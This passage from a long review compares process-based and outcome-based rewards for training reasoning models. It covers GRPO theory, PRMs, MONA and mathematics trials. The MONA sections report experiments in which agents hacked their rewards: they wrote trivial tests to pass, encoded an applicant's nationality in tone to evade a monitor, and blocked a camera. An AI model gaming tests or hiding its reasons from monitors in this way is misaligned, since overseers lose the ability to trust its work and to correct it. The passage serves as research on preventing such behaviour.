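where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Suppose that 4 of 10 attempts have the right answer but only 1 has sound reasoning. Then Pass@5 is 98 percent and CoT-Pass@5 is 50 percent. Palandye and colleagues use the name CoT-Pass@1 for a measure that checks only the final answer, so results under the two names are not comparable.

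Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained on answer correctness. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each trace several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The advantage was small on easier problems and absent on Minerva, which has many physics questions.

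They also offer a proof for GRPO. Let valid traces reach the right answer with probability α and invalid ones with probability β. If α is greater than β and the groups are large, valid traces get a positive advantage on average and invalid ones a negative advantage:

average advantage of a valid trace = (1 − v)(α − β) / σ

average advantage of an invalid trace = −v(α − β) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example with 40 percent valid traces, a numerical answer gives averages of +1.21 for valid traces and −0.81 for invalid ones. With a two-way choice, where half the invalid traces reach the right answer by chance, the averages shrink to +0.65 and −0.44. Training still pushes towards valid reasoning, but only about half as hard.

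The weakness is that β is an average over all kinds of bad reasoning. Suppose 400 of 1,000 traces are valid, 100 use an unsound shortcut that always works, and 500 fail. Only one in six invalid traces reaches the right answer, so the theorem's condition holds easily. But traces that use the shortcut receive the same advantage as valid ones. If training raises both at the same rate until the failures disappear, one in five right answers will still depend on the shortcut, and the reward will not distinguish them from the rest. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce wrong reasoning that happens to reach right answers.

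They repeated the outcome training from the base model and tracked what share of right answers had sound reasoning. The share rose from the first steps, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer correctness and had Qwen3-32B judge the reasoning traces. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30 percent throughout training.

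The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If accuracy rises from 20 to 50 percent while the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays at 30 percent, CoT-Pass@1 rises from 14 to 35 percent, even though a correct answer is no more likely to rest on sound reasoning. But Wen and colleagues did find that the flawed share fell, and the difference between the findings could come from the models, the data or the judges. Both judges are open to question. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of their judge's verdicts by hand, but the judge descends from an outcome-trained reasoner and may be better at following solutions from similar models than a base model's sketchy ones. Ding and colleagues found that many graders object to trivial faults, such as a fraction left unsimplified.

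*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests instead whether the trace affects the answer. Even an error-free trace has little effect if the model would have given the same answer without it. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the causal importance of the trace rose with performance (a correlation of 0.59). In a model with 7 billion, the correlation was 0.22, too weak to distinguish from chance. When the researchers added a reward for verifiability to the answer reward, the traces generally became clearer and easier to check.

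### When a shortcut predicts the answer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, reach a much gloomier conclusion than Wen and colleagues, because they start from the opposite assumption. They suppose that some superficial feature of the training problems, such as their wording, predicts the reward so well that real reasoning adds nothing, and that the model learns this feature more easily. Outcome training then favours the shortcut. On new problems, the model's error is at least

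(1 − η) · δ

where η is the share of kinds of problem on which the shortcut still works and δ is the least error it makes on the others. If η is 0.8, the error is at least a fifth of δ, however many more training problems of the same kind the developer adds. Only different problems, on which the shortcut fails, would help. Grading the steps also removes the shortcut, since it produces an answer without a valid derivation.

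This result follows largely from assuming that the shortcut works on the whole training set and that the step grader catches it. Still, the two theories together make the source of the disagreement clear. Outcome training improves reasoning to the extent that bad reasoning loses reward. A developer can make bad reasoning lose reward more often by choosing problems with many possible answers and enough variety to make shortcuts fail.

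### Penalising flawed right answers

Ding and colleagues tried to remove flawed traces by giving right answers with flawed reasoning the same reward as wrong answers. The policy improved more slowly at first but ended up better than with the answer check alone. They concluded that flawed solutions are useful early in training, when the model can hardly produce sound ones, and harmful later.

Their method, FAPO, therefore gives 1 for a sound right answer, 0 for a flawed right answer and −1 for a wrong one. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so training reinforces flawed right answers when wrong solutions outnumber sound ones and discourages them when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. In a group of ten with 2 sound, 2 flawed and 6 wrong solutions, the average is −0.4, so the flawed ones are above it. With 6 sound, 2 flawed and 2 wrong, the average is +0.4, so they are below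 it. Compared with the answer check alone, FAPO lowered the share of flawed right answers and raised accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions, while adding less than 20 percent to the training time.

Ding and colleagues found that a more detailed reward worked worse. When they rewarded the share of steps before the first error, the policy learned to skip uncertain steps. Early gains stalled, and the traces developed gaps where a reader would want an explanation.

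Palandye and colleagues found weak evidence for grading steps. Of the reward mixtures they tried, the one with 90 percent of its weight on the process and 10 percent on the outcome produced the highest share of logically valid traces, 60 percent, but they tested it on only 45 questions.

All such methods need a grader that can detect a wrong step when the answer is right, and most PRMs are bad at this. Zhang and colleagues tested them on the ProcessBench solutions that have right answers but contain wrong steps. On average, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8 percent of cases, and one trained on PRM800K's human labels found it in 38 percent. The first figure is so low because Math-Shepherd labels a step as good if it leads to the right answer. The best PRM had 72 billion parameters and was trained on labels on which sampled continuations and a language model judge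 agreed, but it found the error in only 58 percent of cases.

Selecting PRMs by best-of-N accuracy makes this worse, because a PRM loses points when it rejects a flawed solution with the right answer. In several open PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have shifted towards grading the outcome. A developer who trains a policy with one of them may in effect be using an outcome reward.

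## Tasks whose outcomes can be manipulated

In some tasks, a model's actions can affect the measurement that decides its reward. A coding agent may write the tests for its own program, and an assistant may change what its users want. By contrast, a model that solves a mathematics problem may reach the right answer by bad reasoning, but it can't change the answer key. When a model can affect the measurement, some researchers argue that grading its steps is safer, whether or not it improves accuracy.

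### The tampering argument

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought give two reasons to supervise the process. One is that many results arrive too late to train on. Nobody can wait 30 years to reward a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects, but experts can assess the reasoning behind it now. People often trust a plan because of its reasoning. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

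The other reason is that a result can be misleading. Developers usually can't measure exactly what they want, so they reward something that tends to accompany it, such as profit or a good rating. A more capable system finds more ways to raise that measure. If it can do so more easily by corrupting a sensor than by doing the job well, an outcome reward favours corrupting the sensor.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) compares ways to train a business adviser. A developer could reward decisions in hindsight, based on whether they turned out to be profitable. Or the developer could train the adviser to make decisions that look good to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly before their results are known. An adviser that can inflate reported profits gains from doing so only under the first method.

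Uesato and colleagues apply the argument to an assistant rewarded for the total satisfaction its users report. Suppose it suggests something to watch every evening for ten days, and the user rates each suggestion out of 10. If it starts with a film that suits the user, the film gets an 8 and later suggestions average 7, for a total of 8 + 9 × 7 = 71. If it starts with a formulaic series, the series gets only a 6, but the user grows used to such series, which are easy to supply, and later suggestions average 9. The total is then 6 + 9 × 9 = 87, so the assistant gets more reward by changing the user's taste. If the reward for each suggestion is only its own rating, the film gets the higher reward, 8 rather than 6. The assistant may still change the user's taste by accident, but training no longer gives it an incentive to do so.

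A developer could instead keep the outcome reward and penalise manipulation. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only for manipulation that the developer can detect. A gradual change in what users want is hard to measure, and it may result from many decisions that each seem harmless.

### One-step optimisation with an overseer's approval

If each action is rewarded only by its immediate rating, the assistant has no reason to do anything whose benefits come later. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method developed at Google DeepMind, addresses this problem (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Training optimises each action for its own reward alone, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future.

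In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy chooses action aᵢ in state sᵢ to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected sum over later steps j of γʲ⁻ⁱ · r(sⱼ, aⱼ)

where γ is the discount factor. Under MONA, it maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Suppose the assistant could also begin with a demanding documentary series. The overseer expects the user to value the series more as it goes on and gives it 9 points of approval.

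| First suggestion | Its own rating | Next nine ratings | Total | Approval | MONA reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film that suits the user | 8 | 63 | 71 | 0 | 8 |
| Formulaic series | 6 | 81 | 87 | 0 | 6 |
| Documentary series | 5 | 72 | 77 | 9 | 14 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the formulaic series, and one-step optimisation without approval favours the film. MONA favours the documentary because the overseer could see in advance why that option was worthwhile.

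The ten ratings already grade individual steps, so grading steps does not by itself remove the incentive. The process version of GRPO also credits a step with later grades, so it rewards an early step that makes those grades easier to earn. MONA doesn't credit a step with later grades and relies on the overseer to give low grades to steps that lead nowhere. Uesato and colleagues' training against a PRM also ignored later grades, because it treated each step as a separate episode.

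Farquhar and colleagues use the term *multi-step reward hacking* for an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps to work. An agent has an incentive to control something if the agent's action affects it and it in turn affects the agent's objective. By their Theorem 3.1, an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control only the immediate state and the reward for the current step. An agent trained with MONA therefore gains nothing from preparing a later manipulation, even one that the overseer would never detect.

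### The three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings designed so that manipulation would increase the reward. Both kinds of training used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus a penalty for length.

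After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make its tests trivial. For a problem about sorting a list, it submitted the same already sorted list ten times, along with a program that returned its input unchanged. Calling Python's sorting function, as the MONA agent did, would have solved the real problem, but the eight extra characters would have lowered the reward by 0.016 points. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more training reward and the MONA agents did better on separate, high-quality tests. The reward ignored coverage, so it did not teach the MONA agent to write varied tests but only gave it no reason to stop. The researchers had to prompt the model to program badly, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

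In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

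The MONA agent scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agent scored well above that and almost never triggered the monitor. The ordinary agent had learned to describe an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and then to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply.

The monitor does not seem to have caused this concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

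The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent could normally score only once, but it could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. The overseer's approval came from a policy that behaved as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the published training data, that the ordinary agent manipulated the camera in 91.5 percent of cases and the MONA agent never did. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the behaviour, which shows that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering how to manipulate the camera.

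The results support the theorem, but the language model tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers built all three settings to make manipulation easy to find. They also tried an auction in which two agents could collude across rounds. That test was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce stable collusion either.

### Approval and eventual success

MONA also requires the overseer to judge an action by what seems likely to follow, without checking what actually followed. Many PRMs don't meet this condition. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah state that approval must not include process rewards worked out backwards from outcomes.

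Process-based reward can still encourage tampering if it grades steps by the outcomes they lead to. Math-Shepherd, for example, grades a step by whether a second model can reach the right answer from it. This method can't encourage tampering when the answer key is fixed. But if an agent can influence how its result is measured, a step that prepares the manipulation gets a high grade because it makes success more likely.

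Farquhar and colleagues tested a grade of this kind on the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the summary's grade. They still trained the agent to optimize only one step ahead, but it learned to convey nationality through tone because the frozen model responded to it.

| Grade for the summary | Does the summary get credit for the agent's later decision? | Does nationality affect the decision? |
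|---|---|---|
| Monitor's judgement | Yes (ordinary training) | Yes |
| Monitor's judgement | No (MONA) | No |
| Reward for a frozen model's decision | No | Yes |

The same problem affects the advantages that Jia and colleagues studied as step rewards. Their result guarantees that training on these advantages leads to the highest outcome reward, so it will lead to manipulation if manipulation earns that reward. A property that makes a step grade accurate for mathematics can therefore make it unsafe for an agent that can influence its own evaluation.

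An overseer's approval can be based on foresight, hindsight, or something in between. In the safest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task. They expect it will often be better to estimate the action's value assuming the agent will continue, since judging a plan is easier than carrying it out. A prediction market might give better estimates, but traders could notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was valuable. If the overseer waits for the real result and grades each step by it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

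### Costs and replies

An overseer has to recognise good steps to approve them, so someone who approves each decision in a chip layout has to know how to lay out a chip. Uesato and colleagues suggest training people, working with experts or giving overseers AI assistance.

Heath's experiments show that the results of training with approval may depend heavily on the overseer. He replaced the ideal approval in the camera task with a learned approver, which estimated how likely a move was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of manipulation, and rewarded the difference. The best version produced no manipulation, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under ideal approval. This was a pilot with 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. As Heath points out, an agent that fails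 at everything has no opportunity to manipulate the camera, so the result gives little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

Even a good overseer will reject some valuable strategies. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA can still improve on human performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after the action, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert. But the policy has no incentive to learn strategies whose value the overseer can't see.

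They accept this drawback for future systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate. For early 2025 systems, they recommended better monitoring instead, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking. Competition may also discourage developers from accepting the drawback. Ought expects strong pressure to optimise whole systems for a single measure, since this almost always improves the measure.

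An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to win approval by making its current action look as good as possible, so MONA does not prevent *sycophancy*, in which an assistant tells users what they want to hear. In the programming task, an agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. This takes only one step, so the length penalty, rather than MONA, removed the incentive to do it.

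In the comments on the blog post, one reader objected that training would produce actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. One reply was that an overseer of an agent booking a restaurant table might wrongly approve a click on the menu, but would then see the menu page and could approve going back and clicking "Book". Another was that an agent can more easily deceive a person about the result of weeks of work than about a single step. That is plausible when steps are small enough to judge, so the choice of step size affects safety. If the overseer is a learned model, the policy can also learn to exploit its errors, as happens with PRMs in mathematics. Rewarding written reasoning for how it looks can also make it less informative to overseers, because the policy may learn to hide its reasons without changing what it does.

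Removing the incentive to manipulate outcomes does not guarantee good behaviour. A series of actions that each seem best to the overseer could still add up to a manipulation, although Farquhar and colleagues think an agent is much less likely to find one by chance than when training rewards the search.

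## Head-to-head trials in mathematics

A model can't tamper with the answer key to a mathematics problem, so researchers who compare process-based and outcome-based rewards in mathematics mostly measure how accurate each makes the model. Their results conflict, but the trials also differ in their graders, models and problems, so the reward is only one possible cause of the disagreement.

### Opposite results on GSM8K and MATH

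Pan and colleagues claim most directly that the better reward depends on the task. They first trained OPT-1.3B, a small open language model, on worked solutions until it could write meaningful answers. They then used the human labels in PRM800K to train two graders with 300 million parameters each, one that scored each step and an outcome reward model (ORM) that scored the whole solution. Finally, they trained OPT-1.3B with PPO on a mix of GSM8K and MATH problems, with a separate run for each reward.

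| Reward | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-solution score (ORM) | No gain | Rose by about 18% |
| Highest step score | Rose by 33% | Fell |
| Product of step scores | Rose | Fell |
| Average step score | No gain | Fell |
| Lowest step score | No gain | Fell |

The percentages are relative, so a rise of 33 percent could mean going from 3 to 4 percent of problems solved.

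Pan and colleagues suggest that training on whole solutions helps a grader handle complex problems but gives it too little exposure to simple reasoning. A grader trained on single steps focuses on whether each step is correct, which they think helped on GSM8K. They add that its detailed knowledge may be closer to real mathematics and carry over better to different levels of difficulty. But they suspect that their step grader was too small to judge complex mathematics. If so, a larger one might reverse the result on MATH, and the task itself would not favour either reward.

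The trial is weak evidence for any explanation because the policy solved so few problems. The paper shows its main results only as a chart, but a side experiment gives a rough idea of the accuracy. A policy trained on MATH problems alone, with the product of the step scores as its reward, solved 2.6 percent of MATH problems and 0.5 percent of GSM8K problems. The MATH test had about 500 questions, so if the starting accuracy was 5 percent, a relative rise of 18 percent would mean four or five more right answers, which could easily be chance.

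The winning reward on GSM8K is also strange because it gives a solution the score of its best step, so wrong steps carry no penalty. The researchers capped rewards at 0.7, so any solution with a step scoring above that received the maximum reward, however bad its other steps were. The gain on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence on whether finding wrong steps helps. Batch sizes and learning rates also varied between some of the runs.

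The trial also did not include a reward for correct final answers. Both rewards were based on the same human judgements of steps, and the policy received each as a single number at the end, so the trial compared two ways of summarising those judgements.

### Matching steps to reference solutions

Palandye and colleagues did use a true answer check. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K with GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. One run rewarded only the final answer, another only the share of steps that matched the reference solution, and three mixed the two rewards. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions and examined some of the models' reasoning on 45 of those questions.

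| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Difference in length from the reference (steps) | Steps that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 | 64% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 | 84% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
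| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 | 77% |
| None (before training) | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 | 79% |

Process-only training beat outcome-only training by 10 points. On the 45 questions, however, the process-only model had the fewest valid traces, about 10, and the largest difference from the reference length. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which says process-only training produced more valid steps and kept closer to the reference length. The process-only model also had the smallest share of matching steps, even though its reward measured that share. The reward penalized solutions over one and a half times the reference length, but this evidently did not keep them short.

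The extra information in the reference solutions is therefore a likelier source of the accuracy gain than sounder reasoning. An outcome reward for the cookie problem checks only the final answer, 6, whereas matching also checks for 8 dozen and 96 cookies, so the policy gets partial credit for correct intermediate results. The last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the final answer, so the "process-only" reward also covers most of what the outcome reward checks.

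The mixture with 10 percent process weight scored 4.5 points below the pure outcome reward, which Palandye and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals. In GRPO, a small process weight can still have a large influence, but this doesn't explain the drop, because it should make the mixture behave more like process-only training, which did better. Suppose all five solutions to a problem have the right answer, two match the reference completely and three match half of it. With a 10 percent process weight, their rewards are 1, 1, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. Dividing by the standard deviation stretches these differences into advantages of +1.22 and −0.82, the same as the process reward alone would give. The outcome reward has the larger influence only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

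Each reward had only one training run, so an unlucky run might explain the 10-point gap. Palandye and colleagues call the gap indicative rather than statistically confirmed.

### Larger models and stronger graders

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on the same human labels that Pan and colleagues had used for their 300-million-parameter grader. They trained each of three policies twice on the same MATH problems, once with answer checks alone and once with the minimum-based step reward alone. All three policies scored higher with the step reward, by 0.6 to 2.4 points on MATH-500 and by 0.4 to 2.9 points on the harder OlympiadBench. These gains on competition mathematics suggest that step grades are not bad for hard problems in general.

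The results on AIME 2024, which is harder still, were mixed. The policies trained on step scores solved 4, 5 and 4 of the 30 problems, against 5, 7 and 3 for those trained on answer checks. With so few problems, this is weak evidence for either method. The runs with step scores alone also used half the learning rate of the others, so the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled.

In *GRPO-VPS*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared an answer check with Skywork's open PRM in the same GRPO pipeline. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the PRM raised accuracy on MATH from 68.8 to 71.4 percent but lowered it on AIME 2024 from 18.3 to 11.7 percent. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which step grades helped on easier problems and hurt on harder ones. But the AIME gap amounts to only 8 of 120 attempts, and a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 30 percent on AIME under both rewards.

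Their own method uses no grader. It divides a solution into segments, inserts the correct answer after each one and measures the probability that the policy assigns to that answer. If the probability goes from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.9, the three segments get credits of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.7. The method multiplies these credits by 1.2 and adds them to the usual advantage from the answer check. This raised average accuracy over GRPO by 2.6 points for the smaller policy and 1.1 points for the larger one.

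Step credit can also come from sampled continuations. *Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with TreeRL, which branches off new continuations partway through a solution and credits each step by how often continuations from that step succeed. The policies were already strong reasoners that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and the tests included two years of AIME. TreeRL performed almost the same as GRPO. The paper's own method, AttnRL, gained about two points over GRPO, but it also filters out easy problems and samples more from hard ones, so the gain may not come from step credit.

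The table gives the average score in each trial. Different trials used different tests, so only the two scores in the same row are comparable.

| Trial | Policy | Source of step grades | Outcome reward | With step grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palandye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reference solutions | 53.8 | 63.7 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | PRM, human labels | 40.6 | 40.3 |
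| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | PRM, human labels | 43.8 | 45.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PRM, human labels | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Skywork PRM | 41.0 | 40.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Skywork PRM | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Continuations (TreeRL) | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Continuations (TreeRL) | 66.3 | 66.9 |

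Excluding the GSM8K trial, the differences range from −0.3 to +1.8 points. Switching to step grades therefore made little difference on competition mathematics, provided that training stayed stable.

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports a more consistent advantage for step grades. Its PRM writes out its reasoning before grading. A Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy trained on these grades kept a higher average score across MATH-500 and two years of AIME than one trained on answer checks. Training with coin-flip rewards brought no improvement, so further training alone does not explain the gain.

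### Equal updates and equal cost

Comparing policies after the same number of updates ignores the compute used for grading. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this compute in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, in a project with 1,668 training runs on six small models. They wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study. They repeated most comparisons with different random seeds because they expected gains no larger than the variation between runs.

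The main step-reward method cuts each solution at five points, samples four continuations from each cut, and credits each segment with the change in the share of continuations that succeed.

A rough calculation shows why sampling these continuations takes so much compute. With five evenly spaced cuts in a solution, one continuation from each cut adds up to 5/6 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 = 2.5 solution lengths. Four from each cut add up to 10, so the policy generates ten tokens for grading for every token it trains on. Grading therefore accounts for 91 percent of all tokens, the same share that Singh and colleagues measured.

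One trial compared a step reward with an outcome reward by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on the two hardest levels of MATH. After equal numbers of updates, the step reward led by 1.5 points. With equal numbers of generated tokens, the step reward allowed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for the outcome reward, and finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points behind. This gap was smaller because sampling continuations takes less time per token than training on them.

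| Comparison with the outcome reward | Step reward's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Equal updates | +1.5 |
| Equal generated tokens | −14.3 |
| Equal training time, stopping when the step reward had used its tokens | −7.8 |
| Equal training time, longer solutions and longer training | −3.3 |

The last row comes from a separate study in which training with the step reward ran for as long as training with the outcome reward took to use its full token budget. In that study, a version of the step reward that used less compute, with one continuation per cut, trailed the outcome reward by 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance. None of the four step-reward versions tested beat the outcome reward.

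With equal tokens, the step reward also finished 9.8 points behind the outcome reward on the easier problems of GSM8K. Singh and colleagues tried various step-reward settings in 43 runs on Qwen2.5-7B, without adjusting for compute, and no run beat the average gain from the outcome reward.

Grading steps with a trained PRM takes much less compute than sampling continuations, but it can still ruin training. Singh and colleagues tried Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the better graders of its size in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, in a version of DeepSeekMath's process-based GRPO. Accuracy collapsed to 4.3 percent, compared with 40.8 percent for the outcome reward, and adding the outcome reward did not prevent the collapse. When they used the same PRM only to estimate the expected reward, accuracy matched that of outcome training.

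Their work also shows that other settings can easily produce differences as large as those in the table of trials. Doubling the learning rate raised the accuracy of outcome-only GRPO by 1.9 points on Qwen3-0.6B and lowered it by about three on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Choosing problems that the policy was predicted to solve about half the time, without using step grades, raised accuracy by 1.7 points on the first model and 0.8 on the second. Cheng and colleagues used different learning rates for the two rewards, and AttnRL changes which problems the policy trains on, so gains of one or two points in those trials may not have come from step grades.

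### Problems the policy usually fails

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a reward based on the answer key with step grades from a judge model that could not see the key. The two worked equally well when the policy trained on the full set of MATH training problems. The step grades worked less well when it trained only on hard problems, even though in theory they should help most there, because a group of rollouts often contains no right answer. The hard set was the 1,758 problems that the starting policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts, and only the reward differed between runs.

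That result is surprising because the starting policy had failed all eight attempts on 823 of the problems, so there was often no correct answer to reward. The judge could also find some of the mistakes in those attempts. New attempts succeeded 13.3 percent of the time without the step it flagged and 6.9 percent with it, while including a random step made no difference. Finding some errors was evidently not enough to replace the answer key.

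*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points to the opposite conclusion. It compares grading individual steps against a rubric, a list of written marking criteria, with grading the whole solution against it. The researchers divided 674 OlympiadBench problems into fifths by the length of the base model's responses. Step-level grading had its largest lead on the fifth with the longest responses, at 13.4 points, or about 18 of 135 problems.

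The two results are compatible, because the first compares step grades with a check against the correct answer, and the second compares them with a grader's coarser judgement. When both rewards depend on a grader's opinion, more detail can help on long problems, but this doesn't show that a detailed opinion is better than checking the answer. Response length may also reflect the number of steps more than their difficulty.

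### Which explanation fits best

Model size explains little of the difference in results. The DeepSeekMath comparison used a policy of 1.3 billion parameters, the same size Pan and colleagues used, and step scores did better than outcome scores on both GSM8K and MATH. In the trials on competition mathematics, policies of 1.5 billion parameters gained almost nothing from step scores, and those of 7 billion gained slightly more. If small models needed step scores most, as Palandye and colleagues suggest, the smaller policies should have gained more.

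Matching to reference solutions is the best explanation for the large gain that Palandye and colleagues found. Their trial is the only one in the table that gave the policy the intermediate results of a correct solution, and the only one with a gap of more than two points. Uesato and colleagues also worked on GSM8K, but with a far larger model and learned graders. They found no measurable difference between process-based and outcome-based reward once the policy had learned from worked solutions.

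Reference solutions might also be useful on hard problems. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts the policy partway through an expert's solution and rewards it for a next step similar to the expert's, so the policy can earn credit on a problem it could not finish alone. But matching does not work reliably. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports no useful signal at any of three model sizes from matching intermediate values, using a language model as judge, or rewarding steps according to the policy's uncertainty. Any plausible signal also differed greatly between linear algebra and logical inference.

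The quality of the grader is the most convincing explanation for the opposite results on GSM8K and MATH. Difficulty matters too, but largely because harder problems are harder to grade. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels does very badly on olympiad problems and already struggles on MATH. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it located the first error in 46 percent of flawed solutions on GSM8K but only 19 percent on MATH. A policy trained on these grades gets much worse information about hard problems, regardless of the merits of grading steps.

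Long solutions also give a grader more chances to be wrong. If it rejects 10 percent of correct steps, using the lowest step score rejects 27 percent of correct three-step solutions and 57 percent of correct eight-step ones. With an error rate of 2 percent, the figures fall to 6 and 15 percent. Grader accuracy could therefore explain why the lowest step score worked badly for Pan and colleagues but well for Cheng and colleagues, whose grader was trained on the same human labels but was more than twenty times larger. Cheng and colleagues also used a far stronger policy and distributed credit differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

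Training can fail even with a good grader if the algorithm uses its scores badly, as in the collapse Singh and colleagues observed. Gadetsky and colleagues showed that tests on fixed solutions are not enough to establish how good a grader is for training. To separate the effect of problem difficulty from that of grader quality, researchers would need to train the same policy on easy and hard problems with graders of several sizes, and compare each grader with an exact answer check at equal cost.

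## Head-to-head trials in logic, search, programming and proof

Harder mathematics problems are also harder to grade, so trials in mathematics can't easily separate the effect of the task from the effect of the grader. Synthetic logic puzzles avoid this problem because the program that generates a puzzle can also generate the correct reasoning and check a model's steps against it.

### Logic

In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such puzzles to train a small language model with 107 million parameters. Their program generates stories that mix facts about family relations with events in which people sell, lend, break and repair things. In one story, Karen sells an ivory chess piece to Charity, who lends it to Dustin, gets it back and breaks it. Charity then exchanges the broken piece for Esther's ebony cane. Esther repairs the piece, breaks it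 again and gives it to Karen, who repairs it and sells it to Eric.

*Deduction* follows the events forward, for example to find who has the piece at the end. *Abduction* recovers a missing event, so if the story leaves out the exchange, the model has to work backwards to find the gap. Esther had the broken piece just before repairing it, but the last event before the repair left it with Charity, so it must have passed from Charity to Esther. Charity later repairs the cane that Esther used to own, which suggests an exchange rather than a gift.

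The other two kinds of question are about family relationships. *Induction* questions require inferring a rule, such as "a mother's sister is an aunt", from several examples. *Analogy* questions give a pair of relatives and require finding who has the same relationship to a third person.

Zhu and colleagues trained the model with GRPO and this reward:

R = w · P + (1 − w) · A if the answer is right, and R = 0 if it is wrong

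A is 1 if the answer is right, and P is 1 if the whole trace matches the reference and 0 if any step differs. When w is 0, the reward depends only on the answer. When w is 0.8, the value used in the main experiments, a right answer earns 1 if the trace matches and 0.2 if it doesn't. A wrong answer earns nothing even when w is 1, so the trial never tested a process reward on its own.

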